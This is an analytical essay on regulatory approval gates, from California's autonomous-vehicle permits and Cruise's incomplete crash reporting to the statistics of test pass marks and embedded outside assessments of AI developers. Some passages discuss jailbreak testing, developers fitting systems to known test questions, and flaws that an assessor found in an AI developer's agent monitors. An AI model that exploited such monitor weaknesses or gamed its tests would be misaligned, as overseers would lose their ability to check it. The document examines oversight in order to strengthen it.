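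Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must first test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which may be driven in other states. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

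According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), no other state requires a set number of test miles. California's mileage requirement for cars is fairly easy to meet, since fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a stage in ten days. It is also far too small to prove that a car is safe. Like the patient counts in Utah, the mileage measures only how much testing was done.

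The rest of the application is more demanding. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to report the previous year's crashes, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic. The company must also describe its safety case, covering topics from cybersecurity to how its remote staff help a car in difficulty, and certify that it is satisfied its cars are safe. Whoever signs its reports does so under penalty of perjury. The state's 2018 rules already required the safety certification, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

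The DMV then reviews the application, sometimes with outside experts. It must approve deployment if the company has submitted everything required and has tested the system enough to satisfy the department that it "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A public official decides whether the company has met a vague standard, as with the Federal Reserve's order to Wells Fargo.

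A company that has reached deployment needs new approval from the DMV for seven kinds of change, such as driving on a new type of road, in a new area, or more than 15 miles per hour faster than before. For most cars, each application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. Ordinary software updates are not on the list, so a company could replace much of its driving software without returning to the DMV. For a similar change, the maker of an AI medical device needs either a new review or a plan that the FDA has already accepted.

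Testing permits expire after two years, but a deployment permit lasts until the company gives it up or the California DMV withdraws it. Once a company is in full service, the DMV has to find a reason to act. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists restrictions the agency can impose without shutting the company down, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

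### A separate permit for passengers

California's DMV does not let companies charge for rides during testing, but they can carry passengers for free with a pilot permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). To charge passengers, a company needs a deployment permit from the DMV and then one from the CPUC, which reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe. The CPUC issues separate versions of its pilot and deployment permits for cars with and without a driver. In August 2026, the commission let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

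Because two agencies regulate the cars, one can expand a service shortly before the other restricts it. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet.

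### What Cruise left out

At the start of October 2023, Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had every permit it needed to run a commercial driverless service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a person hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

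Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV heard about it from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole thing. Staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it instead of describing it themselves. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

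On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it fell back two stages.

Cruise stopped driverless driving nationwide, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to the federal regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. But Cruise had spent the previous year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded, which probably hurt it far more than the roughly $2 million in fines.

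The collision also exposed a weakness in the staged permit process. During the first stage, a test driver would almost certainly have kept the car still after it hit someone. Miles driven with a test driver can show how often the driver has to intervene, but they provide little evidence about what the car would do on its own after a crash. Officials learn about such failures mainly from driverless cars in use and depend on the company to report them honestly. The current rules still let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

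### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Waymo paused the rides and in June filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such cases, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed the rides later that year.

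On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Nobody was hurt on Route 101. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The DMV disagreed, and on 11 November it barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving under both its deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). The rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury to someone before the DMV can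 finish investigating.

This restriction is much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo may have shared the DMV's concern, or it may have found freeway rides hard to defend in Arizona just after California had called them an imminent hazard.

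To regain access to freeways, Waymo must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable and does not appear to have published a pass mark. Waymo's previous fix did not solve the problem, so the DMV should require more than a description of the next one. It could require the cars to handle a fixed number of closures, some staged and some real, with a test driver aboard and without entering a closed area.

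### Why 82% fewer crashes was not enough

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general conclusion. It found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's analysis, which covers more miles and counts only crashes with injuries, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%.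 The size of the benefit depends a lot on which crashes and which human drivers a researcher chooses for comparison.

Neither average could show whether Waymo's cars were safe near freeway construction, because Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways and count only crashes. Waymo's record therefore did not worsen when three cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 without hitting anyone.

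A fleet can also have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in one situation. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on every kind of road, while a driverless fleet has 0.6 per million on most roads but 40 per million in freeway construction zones, where it drives one mile in every thousand. The fleet's overall rate is about 0.64, or 84% below the human rate, yet its rate in construction zones is ten times the human rate. Road workers in those zones get little benefit from the fleet's safer driving elsewhere.

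The average still matters in deciding how far a restriction should go. If the DMV had taken Waymo's cars off every road, many passengers would have switched to human drivers, who seem to crash more often. Instead, the DMV barred the cars only from freeways, where they had repeatedly failed, and let them keep driving where their record was strongest.

### Tesla's human drivers

In July 2025 Tesla started a ride service in California's Bay Area under a charter permit from the CPUC, the kind that limousine companies hold. The cars steer, brake and accelerate themselves while a human in the driver's seat watches. Tesla also had the DMV's permit to test with a driver, but it had no permit for driverless testing or deployment, and it does not appear to have obtained one since.

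Tesla can do this because its software officially requires supervision. Under the DMV's rules, an autonomous vehicle is one that can operate without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. If the driver has to watch the road the whole time, the car is legally an ordinary one, even if the software drives the entire trip.

A car can still count as autonomous with a human in the driver's seat. The definition also covers cars designed "with the goal" of driving unmonitored, and a test car remains autonomous while someone is monitoring it. The DMV may consider demonstrations and even press reports when deciding whether a car qualifies. Tesla therefore has a reason to describe its software modestly to regulators while promoting it ambitiously to customers. In December 2025 the DMV found that the company had misled buyers by calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot".

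Only miles driven under a testing permit count towards the 50,000 needed for driverless testing, and companies may not charge for rides during testing. So Tesla can charge for a ride in the Bay Area or count its miles towards that total, but not both. From 2020 to 2024, Tesla reported no autonomous test miles to the DMV.

Other states require less. When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars. A law passed that year added a permit requirement, but it relies heavily on the company's own statements that its cars meet the rules. By November 2026, Tesla's service in some US cities included the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Tesla could not run the Cybercab in California on a charter permit,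 because nobody can drive a car without controls. Tesla pays for human drivers in the Bay Area but does without them in places with looser rules, which is good evidence that California's gate constrains the company.

### Three hours from the nearest airport

Tesla avoided California's requirements by keeping a human driver. Boeing, by contrast, persuaded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the 1990s to accept tests in place of experience.

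If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner over the ocean, the pilots have to reach an airport using the other. From 1953, American rules generally kept such aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport on one engine. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes, and in 1988 it allowed 180, which opened nearly every ocean route. To qualify for these extensions, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needed about 250,000 engine-hours of service, and an airline needed a year of flights at 120 minutes before it could move to 180. For 180 minutes, the FAA wanted no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours.

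At that rate, the chance that either engine fails during an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,000. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on roughly one flight in 50 million. But a mechanic who makes a mistake on one engine may repeat it on the other, so the rules also restrict when one person may do the same work on both.

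Boeing was designing the 777 for long routes, and airlines did not want to wait years to use it on them. The FAA accepted a special test programme in place of service history. Boeing flew 1,000 test flights that imitated airline service, ran the engine on the ground through 3,000 simulated flights, and had to find and fix the cause of each significant problem. It also had to show that its design avoided faults that had caused trouble on earlier aircraft. The FAA approved the 777 for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines began flying it with passengers eight days later. But European regulators started the 777 at 120 minutes and wanted a year of service before allowing 180.

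The tests could not measure the shutdown rate. Even if every test flight had lasted five hours, 1,000 flights would have produced only 10,000 engine-hours, in which an engine that just met the target would average 0.2 shutdowns. An engine several times worse could easily have passed without one. Engineers knew most of the ways engines fail, so the FAA relied instead on the programme to provoke those failures by putting the engines through years' worth of take-offs and landings in a few months.

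The 777 went on to have an excellent safety record, and in 2007 the FAA made this path to approval a permanent part of its rules. But the tests missed some problems. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s off transatlantic routes because their engines had worn gearbox bearings. These engines came from a different manufacturer than United's. Nobody was hurt, partly because airlines and regulators kept monitoring the engines after approval.

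### When can a test replace experience?

A test is a good substitute for experience when engineers know what that experience would reveal and can reproduce it sooner. Metal wears out through repeated heating, cooling and vibration, so running an engine through thousands of cycles on the ground reproduces much of what happens over years of flying. Tests work less well when the danger comes from situations nobody has thought of. A driverless car meets people who behave unpredictably, and a simulation contains only the behaviour its designers included. To test for the October 2023 Cruise accident in advance, an engineer would have had to imagine another car throwing a pedestrian under a Cruise vehicle, and then the software getting the direction of the impact wrong.

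California's rules mostly reflect this distinction. A company that wants to widen its service can use simulation to support its safety case, but it still has to drive the required test miles. Truck companies can count a limited number of miles from other states, but only if they provide the same reports that California requires for in-state miles. A Texas motorway is a reasonable substitute for one in California's Central Valley, but probably not for a snowy mountain pass.

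Construction zones are now a known danger, so tests could replace much of the experience Waymo still lacks. Its engineers can stage hundreds of closures with different cones, signs, lighting and lane layouts, including the layouts its cars mishandled in May and November. That would be safer than waiting for driverless cars to encounter the same problems beside real road crews. But the DMV would have to choose some of the layouts itself and keep them secret until the test. Otherwise, Waymo could train its software to pass those closures and the cars could still fail at different ones.

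## How much evidence should a gate demand?

If the DMV tests Waymo's cars on staged freeway closures, it will have to decide how many closures the cars must handle without a mistake. If it asks for too few, dangerous cars may return to driving beside road crews. If it asks for too many, safe cars may stay off the freeway for months while their passengers ride with human drivers, who seem to crash more often. Moving the pass mark makes one error rarer but the other more common, so the regulator needs better evidence to reduce both.

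### What each error costs

Suppose a regulator tests AI systems that prescribe drugs. A good system makes a serious mistake in 3% of cases and a bad one in 10%. The regulator thinks each applicant's system is equally likely to be good or bad. It gives each system 100 test cases and sets a maximum number of serious mistakes.

| Mistakes allowed | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
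| 6 | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 58.0% |

The expected loss per applicant is the sum of two terms:

- chance that the system is bad × chance that a bad system passes × harm it does
- chance that the system is good × chance that a good system fails × benefit lost

If passing a bad system and failing a good one each cost $1 million, the best pass mark allows five mistakes on the test, and the expected loss is about $69,000. If passing a bad system would instead do $10 million of harm, the best mark allows four mistakes. At $100 million it allows only two, and most good systems then fail.

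The best mark also depends on what share of applicants are bad. If only one in 20 were bad, the regulator in the $10 million case should allow six mistakes instead of four.

With $100 million at stake, the 100-case test has an expected loss of about $387,000 even at its best pass mark. A 200-case test that allows up to eight mistakes would reduce that to $144,000. It would fail 15% of good systems instead of 58%, and pass fewer bad ones. The longer test is worth using if the extra cases cost less than $243,000 per applicant, including the cost to patients who have to wait.

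In practice, regulators rarely have such exact numbers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that drug approval works partly because regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have good ways to estimate their probability. This is less true of the most capable AI models. A developer can still state a rough estimate of how much harm a bad release could do and how likely that is, so others can judge whether its pass mark makes sense.

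### What a clean record proves

The worst failures are usually rare, so a test may find none at all. Suppose that each trial has the same chance of failure, *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

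In Utah's pilots, an AI system can miss a hard stop only when a patient should trigger one, so only those patients count as trials under the rule. If the system writes 300 prescriptions without missing a hard stop, and 30 of the patients should have triggered one, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. Counting all 300 as trials would wrongly put the bound at 1%.

If a company's cars complete California's 50,000 miles with a test driver without a crash, the 95% upper bound on their crash rate is 3/50,000 per mile, or 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives a rate of about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013, so the bound is about 32 times the human rate. A car that crashed ten times as often as a human driver would still have a 39% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

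Traffic deaths are rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless fleet is no worse than human drivers, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even that assumes a perfect record. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, a company would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

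A regulator could accept less confidence. Car makers sometimes use a 50% confidence level for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. The regulator could also look at more common events, such as injuries, since 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. But a good average can hide a rare danger, as it did with Waymo's cars near freeway construction.

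Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to RAND's minimum, but Waymo drove most of them while already running the service that those miles would have had to justify. It also changed its software during that time, so the miles don't all come from one system. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety before release. They recommend combining it with other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and writing rules that regulators can revise as they learn.

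### Attackers don't behave like random trials

An estimate that jailbreak prompts succeed on a model less than 0.3% of the time would mean very little if the developer got it by trying 1,000 prompts, seeing all of them fail, and applying the rule of three.

The trials may not be independent. If the testers wrote 50 variations on each of 20 ideas, and variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000. The upper bound would then be about 14%.

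Attackers also learn from their failures, whereas a road doesn't change because a car handled it well. An attacker can try something the testers never thought of, and anyone who finds a working method can reuse and share it. If the UK AI Security Institute's testers had stopped after five hours instead of ten, they might have reported finding no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Even a careful test can miss weaknesses that an attacker later finds. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said it had tested its Fable model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. Another private organisation later claimed to have jailbroken it.

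A better pass mark would specify the attack the safeguards have to withstand. For example, a developer might have to show that ten skilled testers who know how the safeguards work can't find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours. If the developer passed, a regulator would know roughly how much effort an attack takes, but not how often the safeguards fail. The result would also go out of date as attackers improved their methods.

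### Five tries at one test

Suppose that an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developer can take the test five times and needs to pass only once, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

The developer now has a 23% chance of getting the system through, without improving it at all. With ten tries the chance is 40%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the system always gives the same answers to the same questions, retaking the test won't help. But if the developer adjusts the system to those questions between attempts, the true chance may be well above 23%.

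Allowing only one attempt would punish developers who find a fault and fix it. The FDA later approved most of the medical device studies it had first turned down, after revisions that presumably made some of them safer. A better rule would require the developer to disclose every attempt, explain what it changed, and face new questions each time. The regulator could also set a stricter standard for each attempt. If the chance of a lucky pass is 1% on each of five tries, the chance of at least one is just below 5%.

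### When the applicant controls the research

A developer can also benefit from luck by choosing when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research and a regulator that sees all the results and decides whether to approve the product. The company earns the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad.

Suppose a good product benefits the public by 1 and a bad one harms it by 4. A regulator that has to decide at once should approve only if it is at least 80% sure the product is good, because at 80% the expected benefit (0.8 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.2 × 4). The company therefore stops its research as soon as the evidence makes the regulator 80% sure, since more research couldn't improve the company's position and might weaken it.

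If 40 of every 100 products are good and research costs nothing, the company keeps testing any product that might still reach 80%. All 40 good products get through, along with 10 of the 60 bad ones. The public gains 40 from the good products and loses 40 from the bad ones. Even though nobody has hidden or faked a result, the public is no better off than if the regulator had refused everything.

A regulator with more power can refuse to decide until it sees stronger evidence. In the model, this makes companies with promising results test for longer. Carpenter and Ezell emphasise this effect, since a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself. But a stricter standard also makes the research less likely to be profitable, so companies give up sooner after a few disappointing results and abandon some good products.

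Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator should commit in advance to a lower standard of evidence than it would choose later. Once a company has paid for its research, the regulator will be tempted to ask for a little more, because it bears none of the cost. Companies that expect this will abandon more products early. If they can trust the regulator to stick to the lower standard, they will keep testing, which benefits both sides. OpenAI's unpublished standard for Astra raised the opposite worry, that a developer might lower its standard after seeing the results. Publishing the standard in advance helps with both problems.

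In the model, giving the company more control is often better when research is expensive or delay is costly, partly because the company's profits count as part of society's gain. The model also assumes the regulator can see how much research the company did. An AI developer that runs its tests in private might report only the one good result out of five, leaving the regulator much more confident than it should be.

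### The case that gates are too strict

Regulators have a reason to worry more about approving a bad product than about delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, while nobody can identify the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of delay. A 1962 law had required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman estimated that the law reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16 (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). Congress had wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so some of that fall was intended. But drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

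Peltzman's estimate is weak evidence against gates meant to prevent disasters, because he was studying a requirement to prove that drugs work. The FDA had already kept thalidomide, which caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, off the American market under its older safety rules. A weaker objection to his estimate is that other changes may have slowed drug research after 1962, since the number of new drugs in the United States also fell by 54% relative to Britain.

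Mulligan adds a case where strictness is harder to defend. In 2015 the median generic drug took 42 months to win approval, although patients had been taking the original version for years. After the FDA began to prioritise competition in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73, and drug prices fell relative to other prices, though other causes may have contributed to the price drop. When nearly all applicants are good, as in the earlier example with one bad system in 20, a regulator should ask for less evidence.

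The harm caused by waiting also depends on what people do in the meantime. Mulligan argues that before Covid vaccines were available, some people turned to unproven and possibly harmful remedies that the FDA did not regulate.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies the two-error calculation to individual diseases. Drug trials conventionally allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. The paper calculates that the best figure is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments. For prostate cancer it calculates 1.2% to 1.5%, which makes the usual standard too lenient.

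These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In a working paper of the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) assumed that half of all drugs in trials work. They also used the same estimate of harm from side effects for every disease, although a drug for pancreatic cancer may be far more toxic than one for diabetes.

The first assumption matters a great deal. Under their best standard for pancreatic cancer, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless if half of the candidates worked, but 72% would be if only one in ten did. A lenient standard might even lower the share of candidates that work, because companies would have more reason to test weak drugs. Still, the calculation is a good argument against using one pass mark for every disease.

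In 2026 the White House used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not enforce the restriction selectively, so it shut the models down for weeks. The Cato Institute objects that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. This is mainly an argument for a stated standard, which could still be strict. Without one, a developer can't tell which evidence to collect, and outsiders can't tell whether the government was too strict or too lenient.

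### When early use is worth the risk

A regulator that can't get enough evidence before release may be able to get it from limited use. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes when this makes sense. In its basic model, a regulator should block something in advance only if both the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit and undoing the approval later would cost enough.

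Suppose a product has a 40% chance of being good and bringing $10 million of benefit a year, and a 60% chance of being bad and doing $10 million of harm a year. If the regulator approved it irrevocably for five years, the expected loss would be $10 million. But if one year of use reveals which kind it is, the regulator can approve it for a trial year and withdraw it if it is bad. The expected loss in that year is $2 million, but the 40% chance of four more good years is worth $16 million. The trial is worthwhile if withdrawing a bad product costs less than about $23 million.

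This only works if early use is informative. If the regulator learned nothing during the year, it would expect to lose $2 million and be no better able to decide. A short pilot can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss a fault that affects one patient in 5,000. Similarly, a model's first few hundred users may not include any serious attackers.

The harm during the trial has to be limited too. If a bad product did $50 million of damage in its first year, the expected loss that year would be $26 million, more than the later gains. Restricting the product to a tenth of its customers would reduce the expected loss to $2.6 million and make the trial worthwhile again, provided that the developer could learn as much from the smaller group.

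Finally, the regulator must be able to reverse its decision at a reasonable cost. A company may deliberately make this harder. American regulators let Facebook buy WhatsApp in 2014 and sued the company six years later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that Facebook had meanwhile begun to integrate the two services, which would make separating them more expensive. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights can't get them back. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access but can't take back instructions that users have already received.

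A company may not invest in a useful product if it fears that the regulator will withdraw permission soon after launch. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a regulator should therefore sometimes promise to be lenient in later reviews, or even not to review the product again.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) argues that regulators should approve a product on less evidence, and keep the power to withdraw it, when the product would bring large benefits beyond the company's profit if it turns out to be good. This is because companies give up on too many useful products when regulators demand more evidence. In the paper's model, a bad product does harm gradually until somebody withdraws it.

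Harm can arrive suddenly. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before regulators around the world grounded the rest. If an AI model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first clear evidence from its use might be an outbreak, so its developer needs to provide strong evidence of safety before deploying it. Early use is a much better way to learn about the risks of Nolla's acne treatments, because most bad reactions appear within weeks and a patient can stop the treatment.

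## How can outsiders check that a prerequisite is met?

A developer can set a sensible pass mark and then report that its system passed when it did not. The public usually has to rely on an external assessor to check the developer's evidence or its compliance with its own rules.

### Five questions for an assessor

| Question | Access the assessor needs | What documents alone can't show |
|---|---|---|
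| Did the developer assess the trigger honestly? | Full results, internal estimates, and the staff who made the judgement | Evidence and doubts that the writers left out |
| Were the tests sound? | The model, the test questions and the transcripts | Whether better testers would have got more out of the model |
| Are the safeguards in place? | The system that people are actually using, with its current settings | Whether it matches the version the developer tested |
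| Did the decision follow the rule? | Dated drafts, minutes and the decision-makers | Pressure on reviewers, or a standard chosen after the results |
| Do the conditions still hold? | Continuing access to logs, incidents and changes | Anything that happened after the document's date |

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates the first problem. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

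The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell from it how close the judgment was. That mattered because Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold by then.

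An outside review can accept a developer's conclusion and still find the evidence for it weak. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

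An assessor has to examine the system in use to check its safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same while the developer changes its filters, tools or monitoring. Suppose an assessor finds that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with weapons, and a month later the developer relaxes the filter because it frustrates chemists. The assessor's report, though still accurate about the old system, is now little evidence of how well the new one is protected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

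The timing of access matters too. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. But such tests usually come late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. To catch such a failure, someone has to examine the company's internal controls while it is still developing the model.

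### METR inside Anthropic

An *embedded assessment* gives outsiders access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that access helps, since a document describing the monitors could hardly have listed flaws its writers hadn't discovered.

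A longer assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Its staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

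On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

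METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

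Readers of METR's report therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but other experts still can't check METR's reasoning.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

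METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work does little to help outsiders judge whether OpenAI has met a prerequisite.

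Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

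In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this falls well short of Altman's promise. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

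Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the pilot's terms with METR's and with the rules for outside reviewers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Reviewers under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal systems, data and staff | OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
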